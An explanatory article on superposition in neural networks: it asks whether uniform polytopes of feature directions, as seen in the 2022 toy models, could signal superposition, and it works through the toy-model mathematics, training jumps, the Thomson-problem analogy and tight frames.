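# Uniform polytopes as a signature of superposition in trained neural networks

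## Superposition and the claim about polytopes

An artificial neural network exhibits superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at some place in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. A layer's dimensions are the numbers it produces for each input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examined this sharing directly in very small trained networks, where the directions representing the features settled at the corners of symmetric shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. A researcher could in principle recognise superposition in large networks by these shapes, but only if superposition produces them there and other causes do not.

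### Features as directions

A layer of $m$ neurons turns each input into $m$ numbers, called activations. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Some networks come close to this in places. For example, the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond cleanly to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

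Elhage and colleagues therefore work with a weaker assumption, that each feature has a direction in activation space which need not line up with any neuron. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If feature $i$ has the value $x_i$ and the direction $W_i$, the activation vector is then a weighted sum,

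$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The features may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be this simple.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but that would exclude properties a network learns before people understand them. They wrote with a third definition in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. The definition matters because the claim that a layer holds more features than dimensions requires some way of counting features.

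In $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can be mutually orthogonal. If the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the inner product of the activation vector with one of them gives exactly the value of that feature. With more than $m$ features, at least two of the directions are not orthogonal. The readout along either of these two directions then includes a contribution from the other feature whenever that feature is active. This contribution is called interference.

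*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition as feature directions that overlap but from which a single decoder (a rule that computes feature values from activations) can still recover each feature to a given accuracy. The overlap requirement distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, with which it is often confused. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron. The recovery requirement excludes sets of overlapping directions from which no decoder could recover the feature values. A set of features can meet both requirements even if it has no more features than dimensions, but the claim about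 polytopes concerns the stronger case, in which there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

### Why sparsity makes the overlap affordable

An $m$-dimensional space can contain only $m$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with $m$. A network can therefore represent more than $m$ features with only a little interference between each pair. This interference still adds up if many features are active at once, but that rarely happens when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Many natural properties seem to be sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

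A small example with colours, from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows what sparsity buys and what it costs. Suppose a colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, and there are only two dimensions in which to record it. Give the three primaries three arrows of equal length in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{red} = (1, 0), \quad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

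A dark red with the amounts $(1/3, 0, 0)$ lands on the point $(1/3, 0)$. So does a salmon pink with the amounts $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, since the green and blue parts cancel two thirds of the red. No decoder can tell the two colours apart, because they sit on the same point. But if colours that mix all three primaries, such as white and salmon pink, never occur, each remaining colour has its own point.

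### The toy model

In a network trained on real data nobody has a list of the features to check against, so Elhage and colleagues invented the features themselves. Their synthetic input $x$ has $n$ entries, and each entry is one feature. Entry $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ with only $m$ entries, fewer than $n$, and then tries to rebuild $x$:

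$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by the transpose $W^\top$ takes the inner product of $h$ with every feature direction, which is the readout described above. The bias $b$ adds one adjustable number per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The product $W^\top W$ is the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, and its off-diagonal entries are potential interference.

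Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the squared error small,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is a weight for the importance of feature $i$.

Superposition is not guaranteed in this set-up, because training can drop a feature by shrinking its column of $W$ to zero. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features, at right angles, and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on sparsity. In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a two-dimensional hidden layer on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network kept two. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

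### Two features on one line

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, so it can be drawn on a number line. Let $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, so the first feature raises the hidden value and the second lowers it.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden value $h$ | Readout before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
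| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly. The other feature's reading is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active, they partly or fully cancel. The input (0.8, 0.5) is reconstructed as (0.3, 0), and (1, 1) is reconstructed as (0, 0) because it produces the same hidden value as an input of zeros.

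Whether sharing the line reduces the error depends on how often both features are on at once. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability $p$ independently of the other. The shared line produces an error only when both are on, which has probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Giving the line to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected error of $p$. Sharing therefore gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. For features that are on 5 percent of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can use the bias to fill in the feature's average instead of zero. The error from dropping then falls to $p(1-p)$ and the break-even point moves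 to one third, so sharing is still better for rare features.

The argument depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best purely linear readout of this line explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become, because it cannot remove the spurious negative value it reads for the inactive feature. The ReLU readout explains a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, about 95 percent at $p = 0.05$, and approaches 100 percent as $p$ shrinks. Directions that point away from each other interfere negatively, and the ReLU removes this interference when only one feature is active, so spreading the directions out reduces the error.

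### From directions to polytopes

A polytope is a flat-sided figure in any number of dimensions: a polygon in the plane, a polyhedron in space, and so on upwards. In a uniform polytope all corners are alike, in the sense that some rotation or reflection of the whole figure carries any corner to any other. A cube qualifies. An Egyptian pyramid does not, since four edges meet at its top and only three at each corner of its base. (Geometers also require the faces to be uniform.)

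A simplex has one more corner than it has dimensions, and its corners are all equally far apart. On a line it is a pair of points, in the plane an equilateral triangle, and in space a tetrahedron. A square antiprism has a square top and bottom, like a box, but the top is turned by 45 degrees and triangles join its corners to those of the bottom. It has eight corners in three dimensions.

The corners of a network's polytope are the tips of the columns of $W$, drawn as arrows from the origin. The two features on a line give the points $+1$ and $-1$, the ends of a one-dimensional simplex, and the three primaries give the triangle.

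Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the general link between superposition and polytopes is nearly a tautology, since every way of putting three features in superposition in a plane corresponds to a triangle, and vice versa. Their substantive claim is that when the features are independent, equally important and equally sparse, training arranges their directions into uniform polytopes, often several small ones in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Three features sharing a plane, for example, form an equilateral triangle rather than an irregular one.

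"Toy Models of Superposition" hedges its claim about polytopes more heavily than later references to it tend to suggest. It says that some of the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and that there is a good chance it is "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". Its guess is that superposition itself will carry over to real networks, but it calls the geometry "much more uncertain". This doubt is about real networks, not the toy experiment. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI, working from an early draft, reproduced geometry plots from the paper with their own code.

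### A different kind of polytope

Interpretability research also uses the word "polytope" for something else. Each ReLU unit in a network is either on or off for a given input, and *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same on/off pattern fill a convex polytope. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats such regions as the basic units for understanding a network and predicts that their boundaries reflect boundaries of meaning.

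Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote that work, told a reader that the two kinds of polytope "exist in different spaces", with his in activation space and the toy models' in the weights. This is slightly imprecise, because a column of $W$ is also a vector in the hidden layer's activation space, but the objects are different. On the number line, the corners are the points $+1$ and $-1$, and the regions are the two halves of the line, one where the first output is on and one where the second is. The theorem about regions holds for any fixed weights, including random ones, so every ReLU network has such regions. Finding them is therefore not evidence for or against superposition.

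### What a signature would have to do

In the toy model, researchers can read the corners directly from the matrix $W$. A language model's features are not known in advance, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions serve as estimates of the feature directions, though how well they match the language model's own features is open to dispute.

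Elhage and colleagues put "Is there a statistical test for catching superposition?" at the head of their open questions. A shape that worked as a signature would supply one. It would have to pass two tests:

- The shape appears when superposition is present.
- The shape does not appear when superposition is absent.

Whether superposition usually produces the polytopes is a separate question from whether they also arise in other ways. Nearly everyone with malaria runs a fever, but many people without malaria do too, so a fever alone is weak evidence of it. Failing to find the polytopes does not rule out superposition if it often occurs without them, and finding them does not show that superposition is present if they also arise in other ways.

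A signature of superposition should be absent when superposition is, and the colour triangle suggests that polytopes may not meet this requirement. Three directions at 120 degrees hold three recoverable features if the features are rare. If all three are usually active together at varying strengths, the directions are the same but no decoder can recover the features' values, so by the two-part definition there is no superposition. Polytopes in trained models also don't always match the kind that the toy models predict. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that the polytopes other researchers found for categorical features in language models differ from the regular ones that Elhage and colleagues had posited.

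The 2022 experiments provide evidence on whether superposition produces the polytopes. That evidence is clearest when all features are alike, a condition that Elhage and colleagues thought real networks almost certainly violate.

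## Small toy models in which all features are alike

The polytope claim comes from a 2022 experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU network, with 30 hidden dimensions, on 400 synthetic features. Every feature had an importance of 1 and the same sparsity $S$, and each was active independently of the rest. The researchers varied $S$ from zero, where every feature is active on every input, up to very sparse inputs. Because the features were statistically identical and independent, any pattern in their directions has to come from the network and its training.

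Elhage and colleagues report that the number of features makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network stores. Very wide networks may behave differently, because *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) associates the small shapes with networks that have only a few active features and a few dimensions.

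### The plateau at half a dimension per feature

A stored feature has a column of length close to 1 in $W$, and a dropped feature has a column of length close to 0. The sum of all the squared column lengths, written $\|W\|_F^2$, is therefore roughly the number of stored features. Elhage and colleagues plotted

$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2},$$

the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature, against sparsity.

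This curve falls as features become sparser, but it has flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the network stores about 60 features in its 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues inspected the weights and found that these features form opposite pairs. Each pair lies on its own line, at right angles to all the others, so its two features don't interfere with the other 58. The network is therefore equivalent to 30 copies of the two-feature example from the previous section. This arrangement persists over a wide range of sparsity, so sparser features do not always lead to tighter packing.

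The plateau alone doesn't show that the features form pairs, though. $D^*$ only counts features, so 60 unit vectors in random directions in 30 dimensions would also give a value of 1/2. Finding the arrangement requires a separate measure for each feature.

### Feature dimensionality

Let $u_i$ be the column $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that feature $i$ gets, its dimensionality, by

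$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature $i$. The denominator measures how much all the features, including feature $i$ itself, extend along its direction. $D_i$ is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, which has a dimension to itself, and 0 for a feature the network has dropped.

If all the columns in a shape have the same length, that length cancels, and $D_i$ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between feature $i$ and every feature in the shape, including itself. In a triangle, for example, feature $i$ has a cosine of 1 with itself and $-1/2$ with each of the other two. The squares add up to $1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2$, so $D_i = 2/3$.

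| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared cosines | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 + 2 × 0.019 + 2 × 0.648 = 8/3 | 3/8 |

In every row, $D_i$ equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, as expected when features share a space equally and leave none of it unused. Random directions are less efficient. For 60 random vectors in 30 dimensions, the values of $D_i$ would be scattered around 0.34, well below the 1/2 for pairs.

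The antiprism's value depends on the distance between its two squares. It is exactly 3/8 when the antiprism has the proportions of a cube with its top turned by 45 degrees. If the triangles around the side are equilateral, as they must be in a uniform antiprism, the value is about 0.366. It is hard to tell from a point near 3/8 on a plot which of the two shapes it represents.

Elhage and colleagues computed $D_i$ for every feature at every sparsity level and plotted the values over the earlier curve. The points cluster on horizontal lines at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with the dropped features at 0. The loss only measures how well the network reconstructs its input, so it does not specify these fractions.

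There is no line at 1, even though $D^*$ has a plateau there. With dense inputs, the network stores 30 mixtures of all 400 features instead of giving 30 features a dimension each, because all the features are equally useful. If those mixtures are perpendicular and equally strong, the average feature has a dimensionality of 30/400, or 0.075, and the network can recover very little of it. A fractional dimensionality by itself therefore shows only that features share dimensions, not that they are in superposition in the sense of being recoverable.

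A fraction does not determine the shape either. Four directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees also have a dimensionality of 1/2 each, but no two are opposite. For a few of the models, Elhage and colleagues therefore drew the features as a graph, with an edge between any two whose directions were not perpendicular. In such a graph, an opposite pair is two points joined only to each other, whereas the four directions at 45-degree steps would form a ring.

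The clusters are sharper in some models than in others. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who both worked on the 2022 paper, later looked into this briefly and found that the structure is often cleaner when there are more features for the same number of dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help.

### Small shapes in perpendicular subspaces

The shapes on the plot have at most three dimensions, while the network's space has 30. The network divides this space into perpendicular subspaces and places a small shape in each. Geometers call the combined figure a tegum product. An octahedron, for instance, is the tegum product of three pairs of opposite points, one pair along each axis.

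Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a horizontal plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the vertical axis:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The five tips are the corners of a triangular bipyramid, which is two three-sided pyramids glued base to base. Heads and tails are perpendicular to the plane of the triangle, so they add nothing to the denominator for rock, and its value stays at 2/3, as in the triangle alone. The triangle adds nothing to the denominator for heads either, so its value stays at 1/2, as in the pair alone. The five values sum to $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$, the number of dimensions.

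Elhage and colleagues found that when five features shared three dimensions in their trained networks, some had a dimensionality of 2/3 and others 1/2, although the average was 3/5. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, whereas an equal split would put all seven at 3/7.

Five unit vectors can share three dimensions equally if they are arranged like the ribs of a half-open umbrella, evenly spaced around the handle and at the right slope. Each then has a dimensionality of exactly 3/5. But neighbouring ribs have an inner product of about +0.54, so an active feature produces a false positive reading in both neighbours. In the bipyramid, every inner product between different features is 0, −1/2 or −1. When only one feature is active, the readings for the others are therefore zero or negative, and the ReLU outputs zero for them.

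This split is the strongest sign that the shapes are real in the toy model. Directions with no regular arrangement could have the right average, and a few could land near a familiar fraction by chance. But to put three features at 2/3 and two at 1/2, with few values in between, the directions within each group need the right angles to one another and the two groups need to be perpendicular. The result also shows that the units to look for are the triangle and the pair, since the bipyramid is only those two shapes at right angles to each other.

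Elhage and colleagues suggest that the network may favour such divisions because they limit how many features can interfere with each other. A feature in a triangle can receive interference from only two others, however many features the network stores. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that many of the shapes solve the Thomson problem, a puzzle about spreading electric charges over a sphere.

### Sudden jumps during training

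The shapes form from a random start in sudden jumps. Elhage and colleagues tracked each $D_i$ through training in one model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped abruptly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made of many small jumps like these. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI produced similar plots in their replication.

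In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) explained this behaviour for networks with two hidden dimensions. They simplified the data to be maximally sparse, with exactly one feature active in each input, and derived an exact formula for the loss. They then looked for its critical points, the settings of $W$ and $b$ at which the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point may be a local minimum or a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction. Gradient descent slows near either kind because its steps are proportional to the slope.

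Regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if there are at least as many features as corners. Any remaining features have columns of length zero. The square consists of two opposite pairs at right angles. For six features, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points. Many are variants of the square with "dead" corners, meaning features whose bias is so negative that their output never rises above zero.

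During training, the network stays near one of these points for a while, with the loss hardly changing, and then the loss drops as the network moves to another. One run began near a square with a dead corner, moved to a square with all four corners working, and then became a pentagon. The change to a pentagon lowered the loss from about 0.104 to 0.069. In a separate set of 400 runs from more varied starting points, the loss again levelled off at the values of the catalogued shapes.

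A run can also stay on a plateau whose loss is not the lowest. Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent in two dimensions "really challenging" and say that a single run often ends in a worse shape because gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements. They therefore trained each model several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues started six-feature networks close to a square and tried 30 random seeds. Of the seven runs that made some kind of jump, three ended at a pentagon, two at a full square and two at a square with dead corners, although the pentagon has a lower loss than any of the squares. Chen and colleagues chose the starting points so that the runs would pass through poor shapes, so these counts are not failure rates for ordinary training.

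One reason for such failures appears even with two features and one dimension. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved that case exactly, leaving out the biases, in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two local minima, and gradient descent can reach the lower one from far fewer starting points than the other. Gradient descent may be unusually unreliable with two hidden dimensions, where the solutions are polygons. Elhage and colleagues found three dimensions much easier, and *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports that results depended much less on the random seed with more than three.

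### Why a pentagon and not a hexagon

Five equal sparse features in a plane form a pentagon, but six often don't form a hexagon. Henighan and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on data with 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand. With enough training examples, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely did not represent the other 9,995.

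Unlike the 2022 experiment, Henighan and colleagues' experiment used a fixed set of training examples, and the result depended on the size of that set. With few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had memorised the examples and spread them out instead of the features. Anyone who finds a polygon in a trained network therefore has to check whether its corners are features or individual inputs. The feature pentagon appeared at about 5,000 examples. Even then, each of the five features had a dimensionality clearly below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attributed to the many ignored features, whose tiny columns together enlarge the denominator.

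*Feature Geometry in Toy Models* (Jain, 2025), a blog post by an independent researcher, gives Henighan's argument for why five is the limit. Storing another feature removes the loss from ignoring it, but also pushes the stored features closer together, so neighbours interfere more. In a simplified calculation that counts only interference between nearest neighbours, the total loss is lowest at five features.

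The exact loss that Chen and colleagues derived gives a different answer. With six features, the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and the pentagon 0.069. The disagreement seems to come from the bias. The table lists the best column length and bias for each shape with six features, with all losses calculated from their formula. The last column gives the loss when every bias is fixed at zero and only the column length can change.

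| Shape | Column length | Bias | Loss | Loss with biases fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

Without biases, the pentagon is the best of the three, and the hexagon does no better than a square that ignores two features. Adding biases changes this order. Neighbours in the hexagon are only 60 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 produces a false reading of 0.87 in each of them. The bias lowers that to 0.25, and removes it when the feature's value is below about 0.71. The bias also makes the network miss weak signals. A feature reads as zero when its value is below about 0.35 in the hexagon, compared with about 0.21 in the pentagon. The benefit of storing the sixth feature outweighs that loss of detail, at least when only one feature is active at a time.

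The hexagon is therefore the better shape for six very sparse features, yet Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon. They think it may happen, but rarely. This may be because, in the pentagon they describe, the sixth feature's output stays at zero. Its bias can take any negative value, and its column can point in any direction if it is short enough, without changing the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

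Chen and colleagues also compared the shapes without gradient descent by sampling weights from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that assigns higher probability to weights that explain the training data well. Pentagons gave way to hexagons at between 600 and 700 training examples, close to the 601 that their theory predicted. With less data, pentagons are more likely because they leave the sixth feature's weights free, so a far larger range of weights produces a pentagon. As the amount of data grows, the hexagon's better fit outweighs this advantage.

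Jain's experiments support the view that pentagons with six features are often unfinished hexagons. He trained networks on six equally important features, each presumably active about 5.7 percent of the time, and got pentagons from some random seeds and hexagons from others. In a pentagon run, one feature kept a high loss while its gradient stayed small. He took that run's initial weights, replaced only that feature's column with the same feature's initial column from a hexagon run, and retrained the network. It formed a hexagon. He reports only one such swap, but the feature's initial weights were the only thing he changed.

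The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Three common optimisers (Adam, AdamW and RMSProp) could produce either shape, depending on the seed. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which Chen and colleagues used, left features unlearned in all of Jain's runs.

Training sometimes misses the hexagon, but that may not fully explain the pentagon in the 10,000-feature network, since Henighan and colleagues trained some of their models from several seeds and kept the best. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Based on the column lengths in the table, the squared lengths add up to about 10.5 in a hexagon and 6.9 in a pentagon, so weight decay penalizes the hexagon more. Nobody in these studies tested whether removing weight decay would bring the sixth feature back.

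The training objective can change the arrangement more drastically. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 variant of the toy model with a quadratic objective, which favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms several small polytopes.

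## Mathematical explanations of the shapes

When features are sparse, a positive overlap between two feature directions adds to the loss, while a negative overlap adds almost nothing. Much of the toy networks' geometry follows from this asymmetry.

### The loss for very sparse inputs

Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active. For $n$ features, each zero with probability $S$, the average loss is

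$$L = S^n L_0 + S^{n-1}(1-S)\,L_1 + S^{n-2}(1-S)^2 L_2 + \dots$$

where $L_k$ adds up the losses for every choice of $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, the terms with $L_0$ and $L_1$ dominate. $L_0$ is the loss on an input of zeros, and it only penalises positive biases. The geometry enters through $L_1$, the loss when a single feature is active. If that feature has the value 1, then

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2 .$$

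The sum on the left is the error in the active feature itself, which falls as the network represents more features at full length. The sum on the right is interference, the false readings in features that are off. A linear network has a very similar loss,

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

except that it squares every overlap, whatever its sign.

For example, a linear network representing three equally important features in a plane has a loss of 1 if it drops one feature and keeps the other two at right angles. If it stores all three as a triangle of unit vectors, each of the six ordered pairs contributes $(-1/2)^2$, for a loss of 1.5. Shrinking the triangle lowers the loss to 1 at best, so the linear network gains nothing from storing the third feature. With the ReLU and zero biases, the triangle of unit vectors has a loss of 0, because every false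 reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

A network can store at most $2m$ features in $m$ dimensions using only these free, non-positive overlaps, by a standard geometric argument. In a set of unit vectors with no positive overlaps, we can pick one vector, $u$, and project the rest onto the space perpendicular to it. The overlap of two vectors $v$ and $w$ changes from $v\cdot w$ to $v\cdot w-(v\cdot u)(w\cdot u)$. Neither factor in the product is positive, so the product is at least zero and the new overlap is still not positive. At most one vector, $-u$, projects to zero. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two vectors, which gives the limit of $2m$. The only arrangement that reaches it is $m$ mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors.

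This suggests why the plateau at half a dimension per feature is so wide. The network can avoid all positive interference until it represents more than two features per dimension. After that, an additional feature has to be worth the errors it causes.

A related result explains the perpendicular subspaces. Any set of vectors without positive overlaps splits into mutually perpendicular groups, each with at most one more vector than it has dimensions. Opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra each reach this limit. Storing $n$ features in $m$ dimensions therefore takes at least $n-m$ groups. Five features in three dimensions need at least two. They can form a triangle in a plane and a pair on the perpendicular axis, which is the triangular bipyramid that appears in the trained networks. They can also form two perpendicular pairs, with the fifth feature alone on the third axis.

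Pentagons and square antiprisms hold more than two features per dimension, so some of the overlaps between features must be positive. The network uses negative biases to reduce the false readings these overlaps cause.

$L_1$ does not explain why the triangles are equilateral, though. Three directions separated by 100, 120 and 140 degrees also have no positive overlaps, so their loss is zero as well. The choice between them depends on $L_2$, the loss when two features are active. Suppose two features have an overlap of $-a$ and their values $x$ and $y$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network then reads $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-ay)$, and the mean squared error is $a^2/3-a^3/6$. Summed over both errors in all three pairs of features, this gives:

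| Three features in a plane | $L_2$ |
|---|---|
| Directions separated by 100, 120 and 140 degrees | 0.385 |
| Equilateral triangle | 0.375 |
| Opposite pair, with the remaining feature perpendicular to it | 0.333 |

Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the optimal strategy for three equal features. In the limit of very sparse inputs, it is only a local optimum, better than slightly distorted triangles but worse than the arrangement with a pair. At lower sparsity, the biases and column lengths also matter, and this calculation does not show which arrangement is better.

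The expansion also seems to require implausibly sparse inputs, but dividing the features into small groups makes the single-feature loss more important, as Elhage and colleagues observe. With 400 features that are each active 1 percent of the time, at least one other feature is active on 98 percent of the inputs where a given feature is active. If the features form opposite pairs, though, only a feature's partner can interfere with it, and the partner is active 1 percent of the time.

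### The comparison with repelling charges

The Thomson problem is to find the arrangement of $N$ equal electric charges on a sphere that minimizes their total energy, which is the sum over all pairs of one divided by the distance between them. The lowest-energy arrangements known are a tetrahedron for four charges, a triangular bipyramid for five, an octahedron for six, a pentagonal bipyramid for seven and a square antiprism for eight.

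Elhage and colleagues derive the resemblance from $L_1$. They assume that all features are equally important, that a fixed number of columns have length 1 and the rest length 0, and that the biases are zero. The error in the active features is then constant, and only the interference depends on the arrangement of the columns. Training then amounts to placing points on a sphere to minimise the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$.

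The comparison is most useful for eight features in three dimensions. The corners of a cube have the same feature dimensionality, 3/8, as those of the antiprism made by rotating the cube's top through 45 degrees, so the squared overlaps at each corner add up to the same total in both shapes. In the antiprism, less of that total comes from positive overlaps. Each corner of the cube has three neighbours with an overlap of $+1/3$, for an interference of 0.333. Each corner of the antiprism has two neighbours at $+1/3$ and two at about $+0.14$, for an interference of 0.260. The interference is lower because rotating the top makes more of the overlap negative, and negative overlap does not add to the interference.

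The antiprism with the lowest interference, about 0.256, is slightly flatter than the turned cube. The uniform antiprism is flatter still and has slightly higher interference, at 0.273. So with unit columns and zero biases, the best antiprism is close to uniform but not exactly uniform.

In the Thomson problem, electric charges repel at every distance, but two feature directions stop interfering once the angle between them reaches 90 degrees. With few enough features, the network therefore has a range of equally good solutions, while the best arrangement of charges is evenly spread. The comparison's assumptions also fail for the denser shapes, because networks that form pentagons use negative biases and columns longer than 1. The Thomson problem also fixes the number of charges in advance, whereas training determines how many features the network stores.

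The physical Thomson problem is set on a sphere in three dimensions, while the 2022 network had 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in high dimensions may often be combinations of solutions in one, two and three dimensions. The result on perpendicular groups supports this when no overlaps are positive. For denser packings it remains a guess, and Thomson-like problems are mostly unsolved.

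### Tight frames and the Welch bound

Frame theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sets of more vectors than dimensions, offers a second explanation. Let $w_1,\dots,w_n$ be unit vectors in $d$ dimensions and the columns of a matrix $W$. They form a tight frame if

$$WW^\top=\sum_{i=1}^n w_iw_i^\top = A\,I_d$$

for some number $A$, where $I_d$ is the identity matrix. In words, the vectors cover every direction equally. Reading any vector $h$ along all of them and adding the results back together returns $h$ itself, multiplied by $A$. For unit vectors, $A$ is always $n/d$. The three colour directions at 120 degrees, for example, have $A=3/2$.

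The coherence of a set of vectors is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a classical lower limit on it, the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i\ne j}|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} .$$

The bound follows from summing the squares of all the entries in the Gram matrix. This sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $WW^\top$. The $d$ eigenvalues add up to $n$ because the vectors have length 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least $n^2/d$, with equality exactly when the frame is tight. The $n$ diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are each 1, so they contribute $n$ to the sum. The squares of the other $n(n-1)$ entries therefore add up to at least $n^2/d-n$, and their average is at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$. The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

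A set reaches the bound if it is an equiangular tight frame, meaning that it is tight and all its overlaps have the same absolute value. A simplex has $n=d+1$, so the bound becomes $1/d$, and any two of its corners have an overlap of $-1/d$.

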